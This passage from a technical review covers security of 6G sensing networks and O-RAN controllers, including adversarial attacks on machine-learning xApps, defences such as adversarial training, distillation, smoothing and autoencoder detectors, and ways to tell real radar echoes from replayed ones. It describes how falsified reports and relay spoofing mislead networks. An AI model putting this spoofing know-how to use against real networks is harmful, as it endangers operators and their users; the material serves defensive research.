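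Bartoletti and colleagues' experiments weaken part of this argument. Their blind attack used no sensing parameters, and in simulation it hid real objects without causing data errors. The point about noticeable interference also applies mainly to hiding a drone rather than faking one. However, their tests were bistatic, while the 3GPP study assumes a transmitter and receiver in the same place, and they did not test several base stations working together. The companies' case therefore depends mostly on the last of their three reasons.

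The meeting's *Tdoc List* (2026) records both proposals as "noted", so neither changed the study. *Where it stands, and how to follow it*, a guide to 3GPP's records, lists the security study as unfinished, at version 0.6.0, after the group's 128th meeting. According to the guide, 3GPP had already approved the architecture and radio studies, and four groups were writing the rules for sensing. The International Telecommunication Union's separate security guidelines for ISAC were also still a draft in August 2026, when China Mobile submitted *2nd Revised baseline text for X.s-isac* (2026).

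ETSI's *Integrated Sensing And Communications (ISAC); Security, Privacy, Trustworthiness and Sustainability* (2026) describes an attacker who transmits signals to a sensing receiver so that the network perceives a manipulated environment and takes an unintended action. It proposes that a 6G system should be able to identify such transmissions and protect sensing signals from tampering. Separate proposals cover the integrity of the equipment and the "immutability" of sensing data, meaning that nobody can alter the data after they are created. Immutability would help investigators trace a decision, but it would preserve false detections as well as real ones.

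These are potential requirements, worded with "should", in a report that represents only the views of the group's members. The report suggests measures for some other threats, such as the probability that an eavesdropper intercepts a transmission, but leaves the target values blank. It suggests no measure for false echoes, so a vendor could not yet show that its system meets the requirement.

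## How well do robust training and anomaly detection protect the controller?

A cell with a valid certificate and approved software can still send false data, so the data itself must be checked. For KPMs and spectrograms, researchers have tried training the model so that small changes in its input rarely change its decision, and putting a separate check in front of the model to catch reports that look abnormal.

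### Training on altered data

*Adversarial training* adds altered examples to the training set with their correct labels. For example, it keeps the label "jammed" on a spectrogram of a jammed signal that has been altered so that the model classifies it as clean. Training then moves the decision boundary away from the genuine examples, at least in the directions that the altered examples cover.

The benefit of robust training depends on which altered examples the developer includes. Chiejina and colleagues trained their interference xApp on changes of 2% of the input's range and tested it on changes of up to 10%. The spectrogram version hardly improved, and the KPM version improved only partly. Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes of change, from 2% to 50%, to make 10,500 altered samples from 1,500 clean ones. Their black-box attack still succeeded, but it needed larger changes to the spectrograms,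 averaging about 0.35 on their measure against the retrained model, compared with 0.19 against the undefended one. This test favoured the defence somewhat, because they made the training examples with the same substitute model that the attacker used.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers to attach to altered examples. Balakrishnan and colleagues dealt with this in two ways for their xApp that chooses a cell for each phone. In the first, they let the controller run normally in simulation, ran it again while distorting the signal strengths it read, and trained it on both records. In the second, called regularised training, they added a penalty to the training goal. In slightly simplified form, it is

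$$\sum_{P} \max\Big\{ \max_{P' \in B(P)} \; \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[ Q(P',a) - Q(P',a^*) \big],\; -c \Big\}.$$

$P$ is a set of true signal strengths, $a^*$ is the best action for it, and $B(P)$ is the set of all distorted versions that the attacker's budget allows. The penalty is large if some distortion makes another action score higher than $a^*$, and it stops shrinking once $a^*$ leads by the margin $c$. The method relies on the interference distorting only the measurement and not the phone's actual data connection, so that the best action stays the same.

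In a simulated network of six cells and 50 phones, a distortion 9 decibels above the receiver's noise cut the undefended xApp's coverage rate by about 13%. Adversarial training and regularised training each raised the coverage rate by about 15% over the undefended model across a range of attack strengths. At very high strengths, the adversarially trained model did no better than the undefended one, but the regularised model kept its gain at 21 decibels. Regularised training also helped when the attacker could reach only some of the phones. Without a defence, distorting the measurements of 10 phones lowered the coverage rate by 15%, and distorting those of 20 lowered it by 22%.

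Robust training can only make a model ignore false differences by making it ignore real ones of the same size. For example, cells at 30% and 80% load both occur in ordinary traffic. A model trained to give the same answer for both is protected against a false report that turns one into the other, but it can no longer use load to choose between cells. The largest change the model is trained to ignore therefore has to stay well below the differences that matter for the decision, and a cell sending false reports can exceed that limit by reporting a very different number.

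### Distillation and what later tests found

*Distillation* trains two models in turn, a teacher and a student. A classifier turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities with

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. With scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, and a temperature of 10 gives 60% and 40%. The developer trains the teacher at a high temperature, then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's softened probabilities as well as the correct answers. These probabilities carry more information than a plain label, since they show how close each example lies to the boundary. The hope is that the student learns a smoother boundary, which small changes are less likely to cross.

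Developers normally use distillation to make a model smaller. When distillation is used as a defence, the student is the same size as the teacher and only the student runs in the xApp, so the method adds no delay. In training, Chiejina and colleagues gave the teacher's probabilities 90% of the weight and the correct answers 10%.

Distillation appeared to protect both models well. Against attacks that changed the input by up to 10% of its range, it raised accuracy from zero to 96% for spectrograms and from 3.7% to 98.3% for KPMs. On the radio testbed, throughput and errors came close to their levels without an attack. The undefended spectrogram model had scored 98% on clean data, and a model normally does at least as well on clean data as under attack, so distillation probably lowered its clean accuracy by no more than about two percentage points.

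However, the tests covered only two closely related attacks. Both use the model's gradient, which measures how its scores respond to a small change in each input. Distillation can make the gradient very small without moving the decision boundary much, so these attacks can fail even though a small change to the input might still cause a wrong answer. Chiejina and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work, including one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used in 2017 to defeat distillation in image classifiers.

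Gajjar and colleagues tested distillation on the same kind of xApp in 2025 and found that it gave little protection. Their attack needed an average change of about 0.24 against the distilled model, compared with 0.19 against the undefended one. They believe this is because the attacker's substitute model learns from the defended model's answers, which distillation does not hide. On the power-saving rApp, distillation reduced the attacker's success more than adversarial training did when the changes were small, but its effect varied when they were larger, and adversarial training did better overall. The 2024 results therefore show that distillation stops two particular attacks, but an operator should not expect 96% or 98.3% accuracy from a distilled xApp under other attacks.

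### Guarantees for small changes

Adversarial training and distillation are empirical defences, so a new attack may defeat them. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only within bounds set in advance.

The best-known method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If nearly all the copies give the same answer, a small change to the original cannot reverse the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the exact limit. For a model with two possible answers, it is

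$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p$ the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof makes no assumptions about the structure of the model and works for very large networks.

The numbers are less encouraging for an xApp. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on inputs that range from 0 to 1, and 90% of the copies agree, $R$ is about 0.13. $R$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. For the 60 inputs of the KPM model, it covers a change of about 1.7% to every input. For a spectrogram of 16,384 pixels, it covers 0.1%. Chiejina's attacks changed inputs by up to 10%. Covering that for the KPM model, with the same 90% agreement, would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would hide most of the information in the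 reports.

With smoothing, adding more noise gives a larger guarantee but lowers accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several proofs that smoothed models cannot avoid this trade-off, though it also presents smoothing as suitable for reinforcement-learning policies and neural-network controllers. Smoothing also adds computing time. In Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, one run took 44 milliseconds for the spectrogram model and 2.35 milliseconds for the KPM model. Running a hundred noisy copies one after another would take 4.4 seconds for the spectrogram model, far beyond the one-second limit, and about a quarter of a second for the KPM model. Gajjar and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests because of this extra computation.

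A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same when a report is slightly altered. If the model was wrong about the true report, it will be wrong about the altered one too.

### How an autoencoder finds an abnormal report

Anomaly detection checks the data and leaves the controller's model unchanged. Detectors often use an autoencoder, which also appeared as an alternative to the filter in ORAN-DEFEND. One half of the autoencoder compresses a report into a much shorter summary, and the other half tries to rebuild the report from that summary. The developer trains both halves only on legitimate reports. Because the summary is too short to store every number separately, the autoencoder has to learn how the numbers usually go together, for instance that a cell with many active devices usually has a high load.

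The program compresses and rebuilds each new report, then measures the difference. Suppose a report holds three numbers, scaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A cell reports 1.5 for devices, 1.2 for throughput and −1.0 for load. The autoencoder rebuilds the first two as 1.4 and 1.2 but gives 1.1 for load, because busy cells in its training data had high loads. The mean of the squared differences is about 1.5. If this error rarely exceeds 0.2 for honest reports, the program flags this one. It would also flag an honest report with an equally unusual combination of values.

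An autoencoder compresses each report into a short summary and rebuilds the report from it. A large difference between the original and rebuilt reports can trigger an alarm, or the controller can use the rebuilt report or the summary instead of the original. Groen and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of a reinforcement-learning xApp that divides capacity among slices and chooses how the base station schedules users. They added random noise to the KPMs in 200 runs. Without the autoencoder, more than 95% of the xApp's decisions changed. With it, their figures suggest that about 70% of the scheduling decisions and 30% of the slicing decisions still changed. However, the autoencoder reduced the distance between the intended and actual decisions by half for scheduling and by a factor of more than 13 for slicing.

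### MARRS and the rogue cell

Aizikovich and colleagues designed the MARRS detector against their own attack, in which one cell falsifies its KPMs to attract users. An attacker can more easily keep a cell's numbers consistent with each other than with neighbouring cells' reports, so MARRS checks both.

MARRS uses 11 measurements per cell over a short time window, including throughput, the numbers of devices present, arriving and leaving, and the average and spread of the devices' signal quality. Each cell has its own autoencoder, trained on that cell's honest reports, which compresses the measurements into a summary. MARRS joins this summary to the average of the other cells' summaries, and another autoencoder estimates the cell's original measurements from the combination. If the estimates differ from the reported measurements by more than a threshold, MARRS labels the report untrusted.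 The autoencoders use long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process sequences and so capture changes over time.

MARRS classified 99.2% of the test windows correctly and missed none of the altered ones. Of its alarms, 95.8% were correct, giving an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and missed attacks) of 0.978. Two standard anomaly detectors were 83.7% and 87.1% accurate, and only a little over half of their alarms were correct.

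It is harder to tell how much the view of other cells contributes. Aizikovich and colleagues tested versions without MARRS's two-stage design, but the published figures for those versions imply a different mix of honest and altered windows from the main test, and one set of figures is internally inconsistent. The results may also slightly overstate MARRS's performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which can't be calculated without examples of the attack.

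### A check inside the control loop

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built into a working near-real-time RIC. One part of the framework searches E2 messages for patterns from 100 known attacks, and another checks whether the code of running xApps has changed. A separate xApp checks KPMs. It collects reports from the base stations, examines each user's last ten records, and writes only the accepted ones to the shared database, where other xApps read them.

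The detector also uses an LSTM, but learns from both honest and altered records. In an emulated network with 50 users, it caught 98.0% to 99.4% of altered records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of honest ones. The alterations increased the average and the variation of some users' KPMs by 20% to 50%. The result shows that the detector recognises the kind of alteration it was trained on. It could miss other kinds, which are left to future work.

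The checks delayed reports by an average of 7.3 milliseconds with 50 users and 76.7 milliseconds with 500 users, where the longest delay was 79.5 milliseconds. The KPM detector caused almost all of the delay. KPMs arrived once a second in these tests, so the xApp that used them had enough idle time to finish each loop on schedule. In a network that reports every 250 milliseconds, as Groen's testbed did, the checks would take up nearly a third of each interval with 500 users.

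Alimohammadi and colleagues let the operator exempt xApps that cannot wait for the detector. These xApps read the raw reports directly, so the detector does not protect them. This is a weakness because the fastest decisions also leave people the least time to intervene. For these xApps, robust training is the more practical defence because it adds nothing to the running time.

This detector checks data as it enters the database, so it covers false reports from a base station or from an attacker on the E2 link. It cannot detect changes that a malicious xApp makes to a record afterwards, as in the experiments by Chiejina and colleagues and by Gajjar and colleagues. Defending against those changes requires access rules on the database or a check immediately before the model reads the data.

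*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against an attacker inside the RIC. On an open-source testbed, a malicious xApp altered KPMs while a detection xApp was using them. The detection xApp's accuracy fell from 92% to 16% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, a type that Chiejina and colleagues had not tried, and to about 10% under another attack. A defence xApp combined anomaly detection over successive records, a group of neural networks in place of a single one, and simple rules based on gradients. It restored accuracy to as much as 84% and 93% respectively. The defence worked less well against Carlini and Wagner's attack, since 84% accuracy still means twice as many errors as the original 92%.

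### Did the attacker know about the defence?

An evaluation says most about a defence if the attacker could respond to it. The studies differ a good deal here:

| Defence | Result under attack | How far the attack took the defence into account |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, Chiejina and colleagues | Accuracy 0% → 96%; 3.7% → 98.3% | Two standard attacks, not adapted to distillation |
| Distillation and adversarial training, Gajjar and colleagues | Attack succeeded with larger changes | Substitute model learned from the defended model's answers |
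| Regularised training, Balakrishnan and colleagues | About 15% better coverage rate than without it | Same attacks repeated on the retrained model |
| Autoencoder as a filter, Groen and colleagues | Fewer and smaller changes to decisions | Random noise |
| MARRS, Aizikovich and colleagues | 99.2% of windows classified correctly | Attack aimed at the forecasting model only |
| KPM detector, Alimohammadi and colleagues | 98.0% to 99.4% of altered records caught | KPMs enlarged by fixed factors |
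| Defence xApp, Kakani and colleagues | Accuracy 16% → 84%; about 10% → 93%, at best | Attacks aimed at the detection xApp |

The highest scores come mostly from tests in which the attack took no account of the defence. When the attacker could learn from the defended model, the defence brought only modest gains. The detection rates above 98% therefore measure how well a detector catches attackers who do not know about it, but a competitor running a cell in a shared network might well know. Nobody has published detection rates for MARRS or the KPM detector against an informed attacker, so there is no good basis for estimating how far they would fall.

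Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest running the xApp in a protected area of the processor that other software cannot read. This hides the model and its inputs from a malicious xApp, but it does not protect against interference over the air.

### Normal traffic changes

Robust training and anomaly detection both learn from past data, but networks change. A new housing estate, a software update or a football match can produce reports unlike anything in the training set. A detector may then flag a cell's genuine reports when the cell is busiest and most needs the controller.

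The published tests hardly cover the conditions of a live network. MARRS was trained and tested against attacks in the same simulated layout of six cells and 50 devices. Alimohammadi and colleagues emulated 50 users around three base stations, without fading, interference or other radio effects. Real reports vary more, so their false-alarm rate of 0.01% is likely to be a lower limit for a live network. The team acknowledges that unrepresentative training data could cause false alarms or let slow, careful poisoning go undetected.

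Retraining a detector on recent reports keeps it up to date, but nobody has verified those reports. If some are false, the detector will learn to treat them as normal, as the filter in ORAN-DEFEND did. An operator could keep a fixed set of trusted data, for example from drive tests, and check each retrained detector on it before use.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in O-RAN, warns that controllers trained in simulators or digital twins may perform worse in networks they were not trained on. Robust training can have this problem too, because altering simulated data does not make the simulation more accurate.

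### How many false alarms would an operator see?

A small rate of false alarms becomes a large number when a program checks reports all day.

Suppose 100 cells each send one genuine report a second, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them. It then raises one false alarm a second on average, or 86,400 a day.

The 1% false-alarm rate is close to what MARRS achieved. Its accuracy and precision imply that about 18% of the test windows were altered and that it flagged roughly 1% of the honest ones. The large share of altered windows also explains the high precision. If only one window in a thousand were altered, the same detector would still catch every attack, but about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

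The false-alarm rate of Alimohammadi and colleagues' detector is a hundred times lower, but the detector checks every user's record. With 500 users reporting once a second, a rate of 0.01% gives 4,320 false alarms a day.

Aizikovich and colleagues reduced false alarms by judging several windows together and labelling the sequence untrusted only if most or all of them exceeded the threshold. In their test, every alarm was then correct, but the detector missed some attacks and took longer to decide. If false alarms occurred at random, requiring two out of three windows to exceed the threshold would cut the 86,400 false alarms in the illustration to about 2,600. In practice they would probably cluster, because an unusual event lasts for many seconds, so the reduction would be smaller.

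### What should the controller do with a rejected report?

With thousands of false alarms a day, the response has to be automatic and do little harm when an alarm is false. Alimohammadi and colleagues sort rejected KPMs by how far they deviate from normal. Their example policy drops every rejected KPM, notifies the network's administrators if the deviation is moderate or large, and blocks the base-station part that sent the report if the deviation is large. They tested only dropping the KPMs.

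The controller needs a rule for filling the gap left by a dropped report. Traffic-steering software already substitutes an older value for a missing report, which works for a fraction of a second but not when the detector rejects a cell's reports for an hour. After that, the controller should take the action that does the least harm if the alarm is false. The interference xApp could let the base station adapt its encoding, which is the right response to a jammer and does little harm otherwise. The power-saving rApp could leave every cell switched on, which uses some extra electricity. For steering, the base station can go back to its own handover rule.

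In Balakrishnan and colleagues' results, a rule that connects each phone to the strongest cell gave a coverage rate of 0.2 gigabits per second. Their learned controller reached about 0.31 without an attack but only 0.16 under the strongest attack. If the rule still gets accurate signal strengths, switching to it after an alarm helps on average only when the alarm has more than about a 73% chance of being real. When attacks are rare, a single alarm from a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is far less likely than that to be real. Several alarms in a row, or a conflict with another source such as the phones' own measurements, might raise the probability enough.

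Blocking a cell's reports needs even stronger evidence, since a mistake leaves the controller without information about an honest cell and all its users. That decision is better left to a person, who will want to know why the detector flagged the reports. LSTM detectors don't give reasons an engineer can read, which Alimohammadi and colleagues list as a limitation of theirs. Groen and colleagues propose using explanation tools to trace which inputs caused a wrong decision and which applications they affected, so that the non-real-time RIC can retrain the affected models.

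## Can a base station tell a real echo from a replayed one?

A base station can sometimes tell a real echo from a replayed one, but not from distance, speed and strength alone, because a relay that sends the station's own signal back after a delay can imitate all three. The relay has much less control over the directions its signal arrives from, so the most promising checks compare directions, either between several receivers or between an echo and its reflection off a wall. Researchers have tested most of these checks only in simulation.

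### Why a shared waveform is hard to protect

A base station transmits at high power over a wide area so that data reaches phones and distant objects return an echo. Anyone in that area can receive the signal. This does little harm on a data link, since only the phone with the right key can read the message. But a sensed object, such as a drone or a pedestrian, holds no key and cannot sign its echo. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that end-to-end encryption does not carry over to sensing. *Next-Generation MIMO Transceivers for Integrated Sensing and Communications* (Han, Masouros and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the protection has to come from the radio signal itself.

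Encrypting users' data does not help either. Encryption changes the transmitted symbols, but a relay can copy the radio wave without decoding it, and the base station cancels encrypted symbols in the returning copy just as it cancels unencrypted ones.

A base station can tell an old recording from a real echo because the data it transmits keep changing. Suppose it senses with 64 OFDM symbols on 2,048 subcarriers, which carry 131,072 values. A real echo or an immediate copy matches all of these values, so the processing gathers its energy into one cell of the range-Doppler map. A recording of earlier traffic matches them only by chance, so its energy spreads across the map, with about 1/131,000 of it in each cell.

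A dedicated radar can change its signal from one pulse to the next to confuse a deceiver. A base station has less freedom, because every phone in the cell must still be able to read its signal. *Three Stages of ISAC Signal Design* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflicting demands the waveform must already meet. Data symbols must vary unpredictably to carry information, while sensing works best with regular, known signals. The power amplifier is most efficient when the signal's strength stays steady, but the strength of an OFDM signal varies a lot.

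The choice of symbols can force a compromise between sensing and data rate. One common 5G format uses four symbols of equal strength and carries 2 bits per symbol, while another uses 16 symbols of three different strengths and carries 4 bits. According to Han and colleagues, symbols of equal strength give the best sensing when the receiver correlates the echo with the signal sent, so the better of these two formats for that kind of sensing carries half as much data. A waveform designed to resist false echoes would have to meet another requirement as well.

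Standards narrow the choice further. Feng and colleagues write that 3GPP's Release 20 studies reuse existing 5G waveforms and reference signals. The main task is to choose among these signals and define how base stations measure and report. New waveforms may require changes to synchronisation, channel estimation and radio hardware, so phones already in use probably could not adopt them.

### Secret waveforms

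Most research on protecting the waveform concerns eavesdroppers, who use a base station's signal to do their own sensing. In *Waveform Randomization for Secure ISAC*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) change the phase of the sensing signal according to a secret key and add artificial noise. Cooperating stations know both changes and can remove them, while an eavesdropping drone is less likely to detect the signal. In *A Secure ISAC Waveform Design Framework via Random Frequency and PRI Agility*, Boroujeni, Rou and colleagues (2025) vary the frequency and timing of pulses in an order that depends on a shared secret.

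*Sensing-Secure ISAC* (2025) describes a signal shaped to mislead an eavesdropper's receiver, and a trade-off between data, the operator's own sensing and security. Han and colleagues explain that uneven power across the subcarriers can make ghost objects appear on the eavesdropper's map. The base station knows the exact signal and can remove the ghosts, but the uneven power makes its own sensing noisier and lowers the data rate. If it sends half the subcarriers at 1.5 times the average power and the other half at 0.5 times, the noise in the sensing result rises by a third when the receiver divides by these uneven values. For a phone whose signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the data rate falls by about 3%.

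An eavesdropper may also learn to undo such changes. *Waveform Randomization for Secure ISAC Against Informed Eavesdroppers* (2026) notes that researchers had tested earlier designs almost entirely against eavesdroppers who lacked the secret parameters.

A relay can copy a keyed signal without undoing the key. The key comes back inside the copy, and the base station removes it just as it would from a real echo. Secret waveforms therefore help mainly against attackers who have to build a false signal, like those in the studies by Argyriou and by Yildirim and colleagues, or who replay an old recording of a fixed reference signal. The same limit applies to a design that Han and colleagues recommend against spoofing, in which the base station keeps changing its subcarrier spacing and carrier frequency. They add that researchers have barely explored how an ISAC system could withstand active attacks.

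### Comparing several receivers

Bartoletti and colleagues put cooperation between separate receivers first among their countermeasures to replay. A real object scatters the signal from its own position, but the signals that make a false object appear all come from the relay.

Suppose a relay 50 metres east of a base station makes an object appear 200 metres away, which is 150 metres east of the relay. A second station is 50 metres south of the relay. If the relay returns that station's signal with the same delay, the second station also measures 200 metres, but it places the object 150 metres north of the relay. The two positions are about 212 metres apart, whereas both stations would place a real drone at the same point. If the relay's signal reaches only one station, the other reports nothing there. This is a weaker warning than mismatched positions, because a building can also hide a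 real drone from one station.

Comparing receivers requires equipment and coordination. *Multi-Sensor Integrated Sensing and Communication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Thomä, Sommerkorn and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing three or more receivers around a site, such as a power plant, that a distant base station illuminates. The design synchronises the receivers, which matters because a strong false copy of the signal can give a single bistatic receiver the wrong timing.

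Stations that sense together also interfere with one another. Giving each its own frequencies avoids this, but each then has less bandwidth and produces a coarser map. Feng and colleagues simulated three base stations 300 metres apart that used the same frequencies and coded their signals to separate the echoes. With 30 megahertz of bandwidth, the typical distance error for a small target was about 1.4 metres, smaller than when the stations divided the band. The simulation included no attacker, and Bartoletti and colleagues did not test cooperation against their own attack.

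### Traces in the signal

A single receiver can look for marks that the attacker's equipment leaves. Two radios never tune to exactly the same frequency, so a signal that passes through an attacker's radio may come back slightly shifted. At 3.5 gigahertz, a mismatch of one part in a million shifts the signal by 3.5 kilohertz, as much as the Doppler shift from an object moving at 150 metres per second. Argyriou simulated a detector that tests whether the signal fits better with or without a frequency offset beyond the Doppler shift. The test depends on a flaw in the attacker's hardware, so finding no extra offset does not show that an echo is real.

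Distance and speed should also agree over time. An object approaching at 5 metres per second should be 50 metres closer after ten seconds. A copy with a fixed delay and frequency shift appears to move while its distance stays the same. Bartoletti and colleagues suggest checking this relation, checking whether the signal's phase changes smoothly from one frame to the next, and looking for objects that persist unnaturally, jump, or repeat an earlier path.

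Bartoletti and colleagues' lowest-overhead suggestion is to watch the data link for unexplained drops in signal quality. This would take almost no extra resources, because the network already measures signal quality. However, they acknowledge that a gradual change is much harder to recognise than a sudden one, and they leave the limits of such detection to future work.

### Detecting a false car track

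Shui and colleagues simulated a roadside attack in which a hostile reflecting panel (RIS) gives the car a false but physically plausible track, so simple consistency checks fail. Their detector therefore looks for the way people drive when they intend a maneuver, such as a lane change, because this is harder to imitate.

The detector learns only from normal tracks, which an operator can collect easily. It divided 480 of them into six groups, three for driving straight, two for a single lane change and one for a double lane change, and then learned a rule for each group. One group's rule, for example, requires a weighted sum of the car's two coordinates to stay above a limit from step 3 to step 29 of the track. The detector assigns each new track to the most similar group and raises an alarm if the track breaks that group's rule. An engineer can read the rule and see which part of the track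 broke it.

In a test with 120 normal and 120 false tracks, the detector's accuracy was 74.17%, against 20.83% for a method that flags tracks unlike the normal ones. The second method did so poorly because the false tracks were designed to resemble normal driving. Shui and colleagues do not make clear whether the percentages cover all 240 tracks or only the false ones. Either way, the detector got about one in four wrong, which is too many for a program that acts without human involvement.

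In November 2026, three of the same researchers and their co-authors published *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (Chou, Shui and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector that works on the echoes themselves, before the roadside unit has calculated a track. The detector takes the echoes from 32 antennas over 150 time slots of 10 milliseconds, a total of 9,600 numbers, and compresses them into 168 features that capture how the echoes vary across the antennas and over time. It keeps the 15 features that best separate real from false examples, and a set of small decision trees uses them to decide whether the echoes are real. One decision takes about 0.11 million arithmetic operations, compared with 69 million and 197 million for the two neural networks in the same test.

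With a 32-element panel, the detector was right 99.335% of the time. It missed 0.91% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.42% of normal tracks. If one track in a thousand were false, these rates would mean about four false alarms for each attack caught. Accuracy fell to 93.82% for a 16-element panel and 71.69% for an 8-element panel. A smaller panel reflects less, so it is harder to detect but also less able to mislead the roadside unit. A version trained only on 16-element panels reached 97.07% accuracy on 32-element ones, so the operator does not need to know the exact size in advance.

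Noise lowers this detector's accuracy. The track detector holds up better when the signal is very noisy, so Chou and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Their results come from a simulation with one car and one panel. The training and test attacks came from the same program, which was not designed to evade the detector, so the 99.335% figure does not measure how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it.

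### Using a wall as a second receiver

In a city, reflections off building walls can partly substitute for extra receivers. In *Physical Sensing Verification for Cognitive ISAC against UAV Spoofing via Digital Twins*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) use these reflections to check whether a detected drone is where its echo indicates. The check is meant for a single base station, and a controller would request it before acting on the detection.

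They start from the hardest case. The relay stands on the straight line between the base station and the place where the false drone should appear, and it matches the delay, speed and strength of a real echo. If the signal travels only along that line, the station receives

$$Y = \beta\,G(w)\,X + \text{noise}.$$

$X$ is the signal the base station sent, and $G(w)$ is how strongly the beam $w$ illuminates the line. $\beta$ covers everything else that happens to the signal on the way, which the relay has matched. Halving the power along the line halves both a real echo and a replayed one, and turning the beam away removes both.

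Choosing each beam in response to earlier echoes does not help the station tell a real drone from a perfectly matched relay. The first echo looks the same from either one, so the station makes the same second choice, gets the same second echo, and so on. Natanzi and Tang prove that no sequence of beams can separate the two under these conditions.

Walls change this because a drone scatters the signal in many directions. Some of it reaches a wall and then returns to the base station, slightly later than the direct echo and from a different angle. The wall acts as a mirror, so this second echo seems to come from the drone's mirror image behind the wall. For a wall that runs parallel to the line at a distance $d$, the image of an object at distance $R$ lies $2d$ to the side, and the angle $\theta$ between the two echoes satisfies

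$$\tan\theta = \frac{2d}{R}.$$

With the wall 15 metres to the side, a real drone 60 metres away produces a wall echo at 26.6 degrees. A relay 30 metres away that imitates this drone produces one at 45 degrees. Adding delay can make the drone seem farther away, but it does not change the angle of the relay's wall echo. That echo also arrives later than the drone's would, because reflecting off the wall adds more distance for a nearby object than for a distant one.

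To know where to look for the wall echo, the base station needs a digital twin of the nearby walls, with their positions and materials. The twin calculates the angle, delay and strength of the wall echo that a drone at the reported position would produce. A one-metre error in a wall's position shifts the predicted angle in this example by only about 1.5 degrees, far less than the 18 degrees between the real and false wall echoes.

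The program then measures the energy $E_W$ in a small window around the predicted wall echo and the energy $E_D$ of the direct echo. After subtracting the noise from both, it calculates

$$S = \frac{E_W / E_D}{r},$$

where $r$ is the ratio that the twin predicts. A real drone should score close to 1. A drone that reflects twice as strongly in every direction doubles both energies and gets the same score. A relay's wall echo mostly falls outside the window, so its score is low.

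The base station can apply this test in two ways. The passive check searches the echo it has already received. The active probe sends a second signal towards the wall, with as little power as possible along the direct line, where the relay must stand. Both methods either find that the wall evidence supports the detection or leave the question unresolved. Neither reports an attack, even if the wall echo is missing.

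A relay could try to fake the missing wall echo. If it has a single antenna, though, whatever it sends towards the wall also travels straight to the base station and appears there as an extra echo that a real drone would not cause. Natanzi and Tang calculate a lower limit for the strength of this extra echo. In the median street it was about 8,000 times as strong as the faked wall echo. A further check therefore rejects detections accompanied by unexplained energy on the direct line. The calculation holds only under certain conditions, including limits on the kinds of signal the relay may send.

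### What the simulations found

Natanzi and Tang pre-registered their evaluation, meaning they wrote down each rule and what would count as success before they produced the data. This prevented them from choosing the most flattering threshold afterwards. They simulated streets with a wall on each side using ray tracing, which calculates how radio waves travel and reflect in a modelled place. They set the thresholds on 12 streets and tested them on 24 others, with errors of up to 2 metres in the twin's wall positions. They tested each method on 7,680 cases, half real targets and half replays.

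In the main test, the active probe confirmed 99.8% of real targets when the twin's errors were half a metre or less, but it also accepted 5.3% of replays, just over the 5% limit. The test covered only 24 streets, so the true rate of accepted replays could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 13.1%. Under the registered rules, the result was "inconclusive".

All the false acceptances came from seven streets where the two wall echoes would arrive too close together in time for the station to separate them. Only one of the 12 streets used to set the threshold was like this, so the threshold was far too low. The scores of real and replayed targets did not overlap, and a higher threshold would have accepted no replays while keeping 99% of real targets. This suggests that the physical evidence is good, but it does not replace a passed test, because the researchers found the better threshold after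 seeing the results.

The passive check did better, contrary to the registered prediction. It confirmed every real target in the 24 test streets and accepted no replays, without sending anything extra. Natanzi and Tang registered its rules before running it, but they designed it after seeing the probe's results and tested it on the same streets. Even with no errors in 24 streets, the true error rate could be as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence, so the result is consistent with the 5% limit but doesn't prove that the check meets it.

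A search without the twin's wall positions needed about 25 times as much power as the probe to confirm 80% of real targets, and it let more replays through.

Guarantees against a relay that shapes its signal are much rarer. A street earns one if the calculation shows that the relay's unwanted extra echo would be strong enough to notice and would not merge with the direct echo. The number of streets out of 24 that earned a guarantee depended mostly on bandwidth:

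| Error in the twin's wall positions | 61.44 MHz | 122.88 MHz | 245.76 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 m | 0 | 3 | 11 |

Doubling the bandwidth raised the number of streets with a guarantee from 3 to 11, because finer range resolution separates echoes that would otherwise merge. A more accurate map made less difference. When Natanzi and Tang repeated the calculation on 24 new streets at 122.88 megahertz, 3 again had a guarantee. Their results leave open whether an attack would succeed in the other streets.

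In a simulation, a controller with fixed rules asked for a probe before acting on a detection and repeated any doubtful probe with twice the bandwidth. With half-metre map errors, it acted on none of 768 replays and failed to act on one of 768 real targets. Repeats were rare, so it used an average of 1.06 probes per replay.

### Where the wall check fails

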